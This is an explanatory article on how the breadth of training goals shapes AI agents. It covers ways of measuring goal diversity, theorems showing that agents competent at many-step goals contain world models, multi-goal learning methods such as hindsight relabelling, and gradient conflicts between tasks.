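# Breadth of Training Goals in AI Agents: Effects on World Knowledge, Transfer and Oversight

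## What a training goal distribution is and how its breadth is measured

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as booking a flight, repairing software or tidying a kitchen. Developers train agents largely by having them practise. The goal distribution is the set of goals an agent trains on, together with how often each one comes up. Its breadth is how many goals it contains, how much they differ, and how evenly training is spread across them.

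The choice of training goals affects what an agent learns about the world, how well its skills transfer to new work, and how hard it is for people to grade, test and correct it. Researchers who disagree about these effects often mean different things by "breadth".

### The objective that training maximises

A household robot works in a house whose state at any moment includes where each cup stands, which doors are open and how full the robot's battery is. The robot gets only a partial observation of this state, such as a camera image, and picks an action, such as closing its gripper or rolling forward. The house then changes to a new state according to its own rules. Those rules, together with what the robot can observe and do, make up the environment. A reward is a number that measures how well things are going. In the simplest case, it is 1 if a cup reaches the table and 0 if it does not.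 The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error so that the robot collects more reward.

A robot that can fetch cups, load the dishwasher and close the windows has to know which of these somebody wants now. A goal-conditioned policy therefore takes the current goal as an input. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action a given the goal g and the history h of everything the agent has observed and done so far. The policy needs the history because the robot sees only part of its surroundings. If the robot could see all of a familiar house, the current state could replace the history.

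Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward, and the average runs over goals:

J(π) = Σ p(g) × R(π, g), summed over all goals g

Here p(g) is the share of training episodes (single attempts) with goal g, and R(π, g) is the expected total reward of policy π in an episode with that goal. Zhu's version also averages over environments.

The weights p(g) can decide which policy wins. Suppose the robot has 1,000 goals, that 90% of episodes ask for a cup, and that the other 999 goals share the remaining 10%. Policy A fetches the cup 99% of the time and fails at everything else. Policy B fetches it 90% of the time and succeeds at each of the other goals 60% of the time. A scores 0.891 and B scores 0.870, so training favours the robot that can do one thing. If all 1,000 goals come up equally often, A drops to about 0.001 and B scores about 0.600, though the house, the robot and the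 rewards are just as they were. (A policy that was good at everything would beat both. The weights bite when the model is too small, or the training too short, to get there.)

The environment does not determine what p(g) should be. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a large language model built for agent work, says that the environment defines what the agent can do and the task set determines what it learns to do. The goals an agent should practise on need not have the same distribution as the goals one wants it to achieve, so developers need not copy the frequencies of user requests. *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the two distributions separate symbols for this reason. An agent learns little from a goal it always or never achieves, so LongCat's developers select tasks of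 medium difficulty. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes turning failures reported by the developer's own employees into training tasks, which shifts p(g) towards goals the model currently handles badly.

The goal distribution p(g) also depends on how often each goal on the list is sampled. In *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025), a baseline that prioritized certain tasks repeated them so often that the model trained on far fewer distinct tasks than the list contained.

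### Where goals enter the training of a language model

Most agents now run on large language models, which are trained in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing and code, and nobody assigns it goals. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate worked solutions, so the choice of solved tasks already amounts to a rough goal distribution. The next stage is reinforcement learning with automatic graders. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the basic loop: a question is drawn, the model generates several answers, a checking program returns 1 or 0 for each, and the model is adjusted to make the successful answers more likely. The goal distribution p(g) enters explicitly when the question is drawn. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a fuller pipeline, with an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that includes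 recorded agent runs. After reinforcement learning with automatic graders, it adds reinforcement learning from human feedback and a final step in which one model learns from several specialised teachers.

The mixtures are wide. A single reinforcement-learning stage of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) included terminal use, office work, software engineering, search, mathematics, safety and chat. The mixtures also change during training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) trained on all environments jointly, then on software engineering in a separate stage, because attempts at those tasks take much longer to generate. A figure for the breadth of the goal distribution at one stage may therefore be wrong for the next.

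### Five things that can vary

The plainest sense of breadth is the number of goals. Our robot may have ten or ten thousand.

Goal depth, which is separate from breadth, is the number of sub-goals an agent must achieve to complete one goal. "Fetch a cup" is shallow, while "make tea" is deeper because it requires steps such as finding the kettle, filling it and boiling the water. An agent can train on a million shallow goals or on three deep ones. The difference matters because a theorem connecting goals with world knowledge depends on competence at goals with many steps. Papers measure depth differently. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses the longest chain of sub-goals in which each depends on the one before. By that measure, laying a table with a plate, a fork, a knife and a glass is shallow,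 because its four sub-goals hardly depend on one another. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates depth (longer sequences of steps) from width (several sub-goals under one objective), and treats both as complexity, which it distinguishes from diversity.

Goals can also be numerous but nearly identical. A thousand instructions to fetch cups of different colours exercise fewer skills than twenty instructions that cover cooking, cleaning and repairs. It is harder to measure how much goals differ than to count them, and this causes most of the difficulty in measuring breadth.

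Then there is the variety of environments. The same request, "fetch a cup", can come in one house or in five hundred. Practice of this sort goes by the name of environment scaling, but the label has been loose. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, a position paper, propose to sort methods by what they add to training:

- Trajectory scaling adds more or better recordings of attempts, with the environment fixed and the tasks largely so. The robot fetches the same cup another thousand times.
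- Task scaling adds new goals, constraints or starting conditions under fixed rules. The robot learns to water the plants in the house it already knows.
- Environment scaling adds worlds whose rules differ: other available actions, other consequences, other observations or other feedback. The robot moves to a house where the doors slide and the taps work by sensor.

In this scheme, an environment counts as new only if it differs from the others in a way the agent could detect. The distance between two environments is the largest difference in observable results that any of a chosen set of probing policies could produce. Two simulators with entirely different code have distance zero if they respond identically to those probes, so they count as one environment. A developer's count of environments can therefore be as misleading as a count of goals.

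Finally, a language-model agent acts through a layer of software, its harness, which supplies the standing instructions, presents the tools, formats the results and controls how much of the history the model sees. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, vary five components of the harness with three versions of each, which gives 243 combinations. They train on only 18, chosen so that, for any two components, every pairing of their versions occurs equally often. For Bai and colleagues, a change of harness leaves the underlying task and environment the same. But Zhang and colleagues count the set of available actions and the form of observations as parts of the environment, so a redesigned tool could be a change to either the harness or the environment.

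*OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports a comparison suggesting that the choice of training harnesses affects how much a model improves. Two models were trained on the same tasks with the same recipe, one through a single harness and the other through three. On the Codex harness, which only the second model had used in training, the first gained 4.6 points over the untrained base and the second gained 20.3. Part of that gap is due to the second model's familiarity with Codex, but breadth of goals cannot explain it, because both models trained on the same goals.

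### Counting goals

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) divides diversity into three components, following work on ecology, economics and technology. Variety is how many categories there are, balance is how evenly items are spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are. These components match the three parts of the definition of breadth given above, and they show what each measure of breadth leaves out.

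A raw count of tasks measures only variety, and it can overstate even that. In the simulated world that Seth and colleagues built, every task of depth six contains shallower tasks of depths one to five, which also appear in training as separate tasks. A distribution with n depth-six tasks therefore has 6n tasks in total, but Seth and colleagues count its diversity as only n, because the depth-six tasks determine all the rest.

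To bring in balance, one can borrow from ecology and use the effective number of goals, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the goal distribution:

H = −Σ p(g) ln p(g)

van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, explains the result as the number of types that a perfectly even collection would need in order to be equally diverse. A thousand equally frequent goals give exactly 1,000. For the robot that spends 90% of its episodes on one goal and splits the rest among 999, the dominant goal contributes 0.9 × ln(1/0.9), or about 0.095, to the entropy. The other 999 together contribute 0.1 × ln(9,990), or about 0.921. H is then about 1.016, and exp(H) is about 2.8. By this measure the robot's thousand goals are worth fewer than three.

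The effective number can understate how many goals the agent learns, because it depends only on each goal's share of the episodes and not on the total number of episodes. Over a million episodes, each rare goal would still come up about a hundred times, which may be enough to learn an easy one. A low value is a reason to check how much practice the rare goals get, but it doesn't prove that the agent has failed to learn them.

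The number also depends on what counts as a single goal. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which describes an open language model, lists 24,667 coding tasks, 50,275 search tasks and 4,417 general tasks. If training drew on each task equally, the effective number of tasks would be 79,359, while the effective number of kinds would be about 2.3. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists 120,000 coding tasks, 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 general tasks. On the same assumption, its effective number of tasks would be about four times as large, but its effective number of kinds would be only about 2.8.

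### Allowing for similarity

More seriously, exp(H) ignores disparity. As van Dam points out, it treats all types as maximally different from one another. A thousand equally frequent goals that differ only in the colour of the cup score 1,000, so generating near-duplicates can produce a large score.

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) addresses this problem with a measure that accounts for similarity between items. To compute it for n items, one chooses a function that rates the similarity of any two items from 0 to 1, fills an n-by-n table with the ratings, divides the table by n, and takes the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. The score ranges from 1 when all items are identical to n when they are completely dissimilar, and merging exact duplicates doesn't change it. A thousand equally frequent goals with a similarity of 0.9 between every pair score about 2.8, the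 same as the lopsided robot. The arithmetic is nearly the same in both cases because the similarity among the goals produces one large eigenvalue of about 0.9, which has the same role in the calculation as the robot's dominant goal.

*SPADE* (2026), which describes a system that generates its own training environments, shows why counting environments is not enough to measure breadth. When the system worked from a corpus of source material, a batch of 24 environments had a Vendi Score of about 16. Without the corpus, a batch of the same size scored about 1 because the system kept producing a single family of tasks.

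The Vendi Score depends on the similarity function, however, and comparing goals only in pairs can miss differences in breadth. Van Dam's example is about industries and the occupations they employ, but it also applies to the robot. Suppose three goals each need three skills, and every pair of goals shares one skill. If all three goals share the same skill, such as opening doors, they need seven skills in total. If each pair shares a different skill, they need six. The pairwise similarities are the same in both cases, so a Vendi Score based on them must also be the same, even though the first set of goals uses more skills.

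Simpler measures work less well. The most common one for text is the average distance between pairs, which changes little once a collection is moderately varied. For example, going from 10 to 20 equally common and wholly distinct kinds raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95. Su and colleagues tested 21 measures on collections of 10,000 items, changing variety, balance or disparity one at a time. Several measures detected changes in all three better than average distance did, and changes in disparity were the hardest to detect. Their items were texts and simulated points, so the ranking may not hold for agents' goals.

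### Distance to held-out tasks

Developers may care more about how close the training goals are to the tasks the agent will eventually face than about how spread out the goals are. They can estimate this closeness by comparing the training goals with held-out tasks, which are used only for testing. In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that coordinate several online services by measuring how similar the written instructions were in meaning. They sorted the tasks in each of four outside benchmarks into four groups by similarity to the training data. The trained models improved on average even in the least similar group of each benchmark, and greater similarity did not consistently bring larger gains.

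This could be good news about transfer, but it could equally mean that the similarity of instructions is a poor guide to the similarity of tasks. For example, "fill the dishwasher with the plates" and "empty the dishwasher of the plates" are worded similarly, while "tidy the kitchen" is worded differently from both but may require much the same movements as either.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, criticize measures based on task descriptions or program code, and instead compare environments by what agents do in them. They broke recorded attempts in 200 environments into small reusable abilities, such as identifying the position of a target, and arrived at 72 core abilities. A selection of 30 environments covered all 72. This method comes closer to the breadth we want to measure, but it requires 40 recorded attempts per environment and relies on a language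 model, GPT-5, to mark where one ability ends and the next begins.

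## Why competence at many-step goals requires knowledge of how the world works

A developer who trains an agent on many goals may hope that it learns how its environment works, but the agent might instead learn a separate habit for each goal. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not require an internal model, because the world is its own best model. In his view, an agent that can always look again has little need to predict.

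An older theorem suggested the opposite. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) considers a regulator, such as an airport control tower, that responds to events so as to make outcomes as predictable as possible. If it sometimes responded to the same event in two ways, with different outcomes, it could make outcomes more predictable by favouring the response with the more common outcome, so it would not be optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to a given event must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can keep one and drop the others without loss. The simplest optimal regulator has a fixed response to each event, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping a model of the system.

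They concede that other optimal regulators need not be models, but describe those as unnecessarily complex. A worse problem is that a regulator with a fixed response to each event may respond to every event in the same way. A control tower that always broadcasts one message has such a mapping, but nobody could use that mapping to predict a landing. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *General agents contain world models* and prove a stronger result. If an agent is competent at a suitable set of many-step goals, one can work out from its choices alone how likely each action is to have each result.

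### The setting of the theorem

Richens and colleagues model the environment as a controlled Markov process with a finite set of states, at least two actions, and a probability P of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and do not change over time. The agent sees the full state, and its policy is deterministic, so it always picks the same action given the same history and goal.

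The theorem also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. A house where the robot can permanently break a plate fails this condition, so the theorem as proved does not cover environments where damage can be irreversible.

A basic goal specifies some desired states or actions and a time: now, at the next step, or eventually, with no deadline. Basic goals can be combined into a sequence, which the agent must complete in order, and sequences can be combined into an either-or goal, which the agent achieves by completing any one of them. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, through a fixed series of steps that must all succeed, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. To do well, the robot has to compare its chance of completing the repair with its chance of finding an engineer. The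 depth n of an either-or goal is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence.

Competence is measured relative to the best possible policy. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best policy. If the best policy would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 54% of the time. The definition places no other requirements on the agent, such as consistent preferences or a particular architecture.

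### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose the kitchen has a sticky drawer that opens on 30% of pulls, and we want to know whether the robot's policy contains that number. We cannot look inside the robot, so we can only give it goals and watch what it does first.

We give the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can begin with a pull, then make ten attempts at the drawer, which must open at most k times. Or it can begin with a push, then make ten attempts in which the drawer must open more than k times. The first pull or push does not count as an attempt. After each attempt the robot returns to the closed drawer, which it can always do because every state is reachable and there is no deadline. Every attempt is the same action in the same state, so the robot cannot improve its odds by pulling harder, and after the first move only chance determines whether it succeeds. No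 run of ten attempts can satisfy both conditions, so the first move shows which one the robot has chosen.

The number of openings follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances:

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | push |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | push |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | push |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | pull |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | pull |

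As we raise k, an optimal robot switches from pushing to pulling at k = 3. Dividing the switching point by the number of attempts gives an estimated probability of 0.3. The exact match with the true value is partly luck, because the robot would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35. More attempts narrow that range.

The switching point is less exact for a less competent robot. With δ = 0.4, the robot may choose a branch whose chance is at least 60% of the better one's. At k = 2 the worse branch has 62% of the better one's chance, so the robot may already switch there. If it does, our estimate would be 0.2. With δ = 0.1, it must choose the better branch for every k in the table.

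Each attempt involves two sub-goals (get to the drawer and pull, then see the required result), and the opening move adds one more. A goal with N attempts therefore has depth 2N + 1, so ten attempts give a depth of 21. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state yields a complete world model. Richens and colleagues present this as an algorithm that requires observing only the agent's choices.

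### How accurate the model must be

Theorem 1 of the paper bounds the gap between the recovered estimate P̂ and the true probability P:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Take a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1. At depth 51, which allows 25 attempts, the error is at most about 0.105. At depth 5,001 it is at most about 0.0105. A tenfold gain in accuracy thus takes about a hundred times the depth. (When δ is small and n large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.)

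Deeper goals can compensate for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may fall short of the best possible success rate by 90%, but if it meets that standard on goals of depth 5,001, the error bound is about 0.032, which is tighter than the bound for the far more reliable agent at depth 51. For any δ below 1, the error bound approaches zero as goal depth increases.

The error bound is least informative for rare events. For P = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, it is about 0.0067, more than six times P. With 25 attempts, an optimal robot makes the same choices whether the event never happens or happens on 2.7% of tries, because betting that it will not happen at all is better in either case. Guaranteeing an error no larger than P requires a depth of about 2,200, and guaranteeing one no larger than a tenth of P requires about 222,000. An agent can therefore be very good at fairly deep goals without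 knowing that the drawer will fall on someone's foot about once in every thousand pulls.

### Goals that end at the next step

The bound gives no useful information at n = 1, and no other method could do better for goals about only the next state. Richens and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that even if an agent is optimal at every such goal, its choices place no limit on any transition probability.

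Their proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every policy is optimal. The conclusion doesn't depend on such exact ties, which may be rare. Suppose the robot's actions have their usual effects on one step in a thousand, and on all other steps a lottery determines how the house changes, whatever the robot does. The best action for each next-step goal is the same as before, because the lottery adds equally to every action's chance of reaching the goal. But the transition probabilities now depend almost entirely on the lottery, whose odds could be anything.

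An agent with only immediate goals has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. The repeated attempts at the drawer require the robot to know this too, because it has to compare an unknown probability with a known count. The theorem is also relevant to proposals to make agents safer by restricting them to immediate goals.

### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering, an average of 5 to 100 tries for each state-action pair. They trained ten agents for each training length and queried them with goals of depth 10 to 600, using a simplified algorithm that compares runs of successes with runs of failures.

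At depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Asking deeper questions helped much less. For the least experienced agents, going from depth 10 to depth 600 cut the error only from 0.171 to 0.155. This is probably because the algorithm recovers the model the agent acts on, including its mistakes. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is competent according to its own mistaken model, the algorithm returns that model.

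Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, so δ = 1, and the formula in Theorem 1 divides by zero and guarantees nothing. The algorithm still recovered fairly accurate models, and the average error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average shortfall stayed within 4%. Good average performance was enough for this recovery, which is encouraging for overseers who might want to check an agent's plans against a recovered model. The experiment shows that the recovery method tolerates failures. But each agent had an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment is not evidence that an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

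### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

Real agents often choose at random among actions and rarely see the whole state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

If the agent can act randomly, the argument requires a failure rate below one half. A robot that chooses between the two branches by tossing a coin achieves, on average, at least half of the better branch's chance of success without knowing anything about the drawer. With a failure rate below one half, the robot must favour the better branch whenever the difference is large, so its preferences still reveal the probability. The guarantee is looser, though. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 25 attempts, Cifuentes's bound is about 0.19, compared with 0.105 for a deterministic agent.

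Cifuentes points out that the extension to partial observation is odd, because it holds even for a robot in total darkness, to which every state looks the same. The goals refer to the true state of the drawer, not to what the robot can see, and they have no deadline. The robot can therefore move at random and will eventually make the required attempts, without noticing when it has finished. Only its first move takes intelligence, because the robot must know the odds to choose it. If the goals referred to observations instead, the robot could be optimal while knowing nothing about the house. The result might also fail if the robot were penalized for taking too long. It is still largely unknown what an agent with a camera must learn about the parts of the house it cannot see.

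Cifuentes's third result simplifies the goals. With 25 attempts, each either-or goal in the original proof combines every possible order of successes and failures, about 33.6 million sequences. Cifuentes needs only two sequences, one in which the drawer opens r times in a row and one in which it stays shut s times in a row. If P is 0.3, an optimal robot prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.343) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row (0.240). Those two choices, on goals no deeper than 9, show that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, which is faster than the general bound in Theorem 1.

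### What this implies about breadth

Theorem 1 in Richens and colleagues assumes an agent that is competent at every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses far fewer goals. For each transition, it needs only about as many either-or goals as there are attempts, and all of them are variations on one task in one setting. These goals are informative because of their depth, and a measure of breadth that accounts for similarity would give them a low score.

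Roughly, the variety of goals determines which parts of the environment an agent must know about, and their depth determines how precisely. Goals about the drawer reveal nothing about the stove, however deep they are, so a complete model requires a family of goals for every transition.

A robot has to know the odds of success when it must choose between courses of action that may fail. Giving it more goals, or goals with more sub-goals, doesn't by itself require that knowledge. If every goal is of the form "be in this room eventually", the robot can wander at random and succeed every time, whether its list has one room or ten thousand. It can complete a sequence of fifty such goals the same way. A developer who counts goals or sub-goals could therefore miss whether the robot ever has to make such a choice.

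At the other extreme, an agent with a single objective still needs some knowledge of its environment. *How much information does an optimal policy contain*, an explainer of a related mathematical paper, considers an agent that maximises one reward over the states of its environment. If every environment is equally likely beforehand, learning the optimal policy gives log₂(number of actions) bits of information about the environment for each state, or about 46 bits for 20 states and 5 actions. A full table of transition probabilities for an environment of that size has 1,900 independent entries, so 46 bits is only a small part of what there is to know about it.

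The theorem also concerns the competence an agent has reached and does not cover how to train one. The agents in the experiment wandered, built a model and planned with it, without practising any goals. Broad training on deep goals may be a good way to produce the required knowledge, since an agent cannot keep succeeding without it, but whether it does so is an empirical question. Most developers also do not train agents on goals like "open the drawer at most eight times in 25 attempts". Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would support the same conclusion, but they have not shown this for tasks such as booking flights or repairing software.

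The theorem also does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would count as a competent agent, and one could recover the transition probabilities from it, even though it never predicts anything. The paper's title in the conference proceedings is *General agents need world models*, but "contain" describes what the proof establishes more accurately than "need".

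Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, and that this strengthens the case for building agents with explicit world models. The first conclusion follows if it means that a generally competent agent must end up with knowledge of how the world works. The second is weaker, because if a developer can train an agent to competence by trial and error alone, the theorem guarantees that the policy already contains this knowledge, and there may be no need to build a separate model. Explicit models might still take fewer resources to train or be easier to inspect, but the theorem does not establish either advantage.

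### Competence in patches

Theorem 1 becomes informative when an agent keeps a fixed failure rate on deep goals, which is a demanding condition. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study deterministic agents that choose actions using only the current state and goal. They prove that unless such an agent is perfect, for any performance standard there is a depth at which it falls below that standard on some goal. This is plausible because small shortfalls compound. A robot that achieves 99% of the best possible success rate on each of 69 independent steps achieves less than half the best possible rate overall.

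They therefore require competence only on goals whose best possible success rate depends on a single transition. If the agent does well on those goals, the probability of that transition can be inferred from its choices, even if it does badly on other goals. One part of their error bound shrinks as 1/n, but another depends on the failure rate and does not shrink. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this second part stays at about 0.03 however deep the goals are, so the bound is most useful for nearly perfect agents and moderate depths.

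In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions where the agent's choices had passed their test, and a pen and paper at transitions where they had not. The agent found near-optimal routes to the key and the door, but on the way to the pen and paper it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. Real agents are probably closer to this uneven competence than to uniform competence. The result also suggests that developers should direct practice at the bottlenecks that many goals share, as Lu and colleagues recommend. However, the test can certify that an agent knows the probability of a transition only if the tester already knows that probability or has a good estimate of it.

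### New goals and new environments

These results all concern new goals in an environment whose rules stay the same. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a theorem about agents that face changed environments. They consider an agent that makes one decision based on what it observes. An intervention then alters the environment's variables, for example by fixing one at a certain value. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain.

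Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such problems, one can recover a full causal model from the decisions of an agent that chooses optimally after every intervention of this kind. The model covers everything that influences the outcome, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may omit weak causal links.

They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor can't experiment on the patients to find out what works. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms, not just which symptoms usually occur together.

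Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to adapt to new goals. Their argument is a general version of the following example. In our robot's house, the temperature of the living room and the reading on the thermometer rise and fall together. To pursue any goal under the usual rules, the robot needs to know how its actions change the pair. It doesn't need to know which of the two drives the other, and it can't learn this from the transition probabilities, which fit either direction equally well. But if somebody holds a match to the thermometer, a robot that has the direction wrong will expect the room to be hot.

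The extra knowledge also helps with new goals, because an agent with a causal model can in principle work out a good policy for any objective that concerns the same variables. On this theory, adding goals in one house broadens an agent's training in a different way from adding houses with different rules. However, the 2024 theorem covers only decisions that do not themselves change the environment before the outcome, which excludes most of what a household robot does. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that do, but they have not proved it. The theorem also assumes that the agent copes with every intervention on every variable. An agent that copes with fewer would presumably need only part of the causal model.

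Even when an agent needs a causal model, its training may not supply one. A robot that has only observed the temperature and a thermometer's reading change together cannot tell from those observations which causes the other, and more observations of the same kind will not help. It has to see what happens when someone changes one of them directly, or start with assumptions that rule out the wrong answer.

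## How one agent learns from many goals at once

A goal changes what counts as success but not how the environment works, so whatever happens while an agent pursues one goal is evidence about the others. This is partly why training on many goals is practical. If an agent learned from each attempt only about the goal it was pursuing, ten thousand goals could take ten thousand times as much practice as one.

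### One estimate for every goal

Many agents learn a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. In 2015 Schaul and colleagues added the goal as an input to the neural network that estimates this value. Their universal value function, Q(s, a, g), gives an estimate for any combination of state, action and goal. Because all the estimates come from one network, practice at reaching the stove can improve the estimate for reaching the fridge beside it.

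Kaelbling had already worked out in 1993 how to learn about every goal from a single step. When action a takes the agent from s to s′, this rule updates the estimate for each goal g:

Q(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, g) + α [ r(g) + γ max Q(s′, b, g) ]

Here r(g) is the reward for the step if g were the goal, the maximum is over the next actions b, α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ, a number just below 1, makes early success worth more than late success. The rule does not include the goal the agent was actually pursuing.

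Suppose our robot sets out from the hall for the bedroom, takes a wrong turn, and passes through the kitchen and the pantry into the cellar. As an attempt to reach the bedroom, the trip earns nothing. Relabelling, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017 as "hindsight experience replay", replaces the intended goal with one the robot did reach, so the same trip becomes a successful journey to the cellar. It is also a successful journey to the kitchen and to the pantry. With a reward of 1 for arriving, γ = 0.9, α = 1, all estimates starting at zero, and updates running backwards from the last move, the robot learns this:

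| Move | Bedroom | Kitchen | Pantry | Cellar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Kitchen to pantry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Pantry to cellar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One failed trip has produced six useful estimates. A trip of 50 moves that never visits the same state twice would produce 1,275.

Relabelling can mislead an agent when outcomes depend partly on chance. The sticky drawer from the previous section opens on 30% of pulls. If the robot trained only on relabelled attempts, it would label every failed pull "drawer shut" and every successful one "drawer open". The examples for "drawer open" would then all be successes, and the robot would conclude that pulling always works. Training on the original goals as well reduces this error, and updating the robot's estimate for "drawer open" after every pull, failed or not, removes it.

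*Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning* (Veeriah, Oh and Singh, 2018) tested the all-goals idea with a neural network. The simulated world had two rooms, a door worked by switches, and a block the agent could push. Each goal was to make the world match one of 5,728 possible pictures. After every move, the agent updated its estimates for 16 randomly chosen goals, using 32 moves from its memory. An on-policy baseline had the same network and made the same number of updates, but it learned only about the goal it had just been pursuing.

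The many-goals agent mastered every goal after about 3 million steps, while the baseline mastered almost none. In a second experiment, Veeriah and colleagues withheld a random set of goals from training. The many-goals agent achieved 60% of the withheld goals and the baseline achieved none.

Both agents could practice the same goals, so the comparison shows the value of learning about many goals from each step, but not how many goals an agent should have. The baseline scored zero because it had learned too little to transfer, so its score isn't evidence that transfer failed. The 60% score is more informative about transfer. The network failed on 40% of the held-out pictures, even though each showed the same agent, block and door in a new arrangement.

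Practice at many goals can also help an agent with a single one. For each of 49 Atari video games, Veeriah and colleagues trained an agent to reach randomly chosen screens for the first tenth of training and to play the game for the rest. The median score was about a fifth higher than when agents spent all their training on the game.

### One model of the world for every goal

An agent can also share experience across goals by learning a world model. Each move shows what an action did in a given state, so attempts at any goal can train the same model. The agent applies the goal afterwards, when it uses the model to compare plans or to practise in simulation.

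*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent with two policies that share a world model. The explorer policy seeks situations where several copies of the model make different predictions about what will happen next, because the agent has learned least about those. The achiever policy takes images from the agent's past as goals and practises reaching them inside the model. This practice replaces relabelling, since the model can generate new attempts at any goal. In tests with 40 goal images across four simulated robot environments, the agent could reach many of the goals without further training, including some that required moving several kitchen objects.

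Even with a shared world model, the achiever needs a good measure of how close it is to the goal. Mendonca and colleagues found that visual similarity worked for body poses, but in scenes with objects it rewarded the robot for putting its own arm in the right place and ignoring the rest. They got better results in those scenes by estimating how many steps separated two images.

### Why more tasks can make an agent worse

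*Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) describes destructive interference, in which an agent trained on several tasks together with a shared network does worse on one of them than an agent trained on that task alone.

Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, and each task's gradient determines the direction in which a step helps that task most. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) defines a conflict as a negative cosine between two tasks' gradients, so a step in the best direction for one task sets the other back.

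Suppose a network has two parameters, and task A improves fastest in the direction (3, 1) and task B in the direction (−1, 1). For a small step, each task's gain is proportional to the dot product of the step with that task's direction. Training on B alone would move the parameters by (−1, 1), and B would gain 2. Training on both tasks by adding their directions would move the parameters by (2, 2), and A would gain 8 while B would gain nothing.

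Unequal rewards make this worse. If A's rewards are large enough to make its direction (30, 10), the combined step is (29, 11) and B loses 18. A takes priority because its rewards are larger, even though the developer never decided that A mattered more.

One remedy, called gradient surgery, removes the part of each task's step that opposes the other task. With the original directions, the combined step becomes (1.6, 3.2), so A still gains 8 and B now gains 1.6. Another approach protects the parameters that matter most to each task. *Soft Conflict-Resolution Decision Transformer for Offline Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with adjustable masks and reports a 7.6% improvement over the previous best method on 50 robot-arm tasks.

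Conflicts seem to be worst in the value function. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) found that gradients disagreed more sharply in the network that estimates values than in the network that picks actions. This is plausible, because two goals may call for the same movement but yield very different rewards. On 10 tasks in the same benchmark, an ordinary network outperformed designs made for multi-task learning, but on 50 tasks the best of those designs led by roughly 16%.

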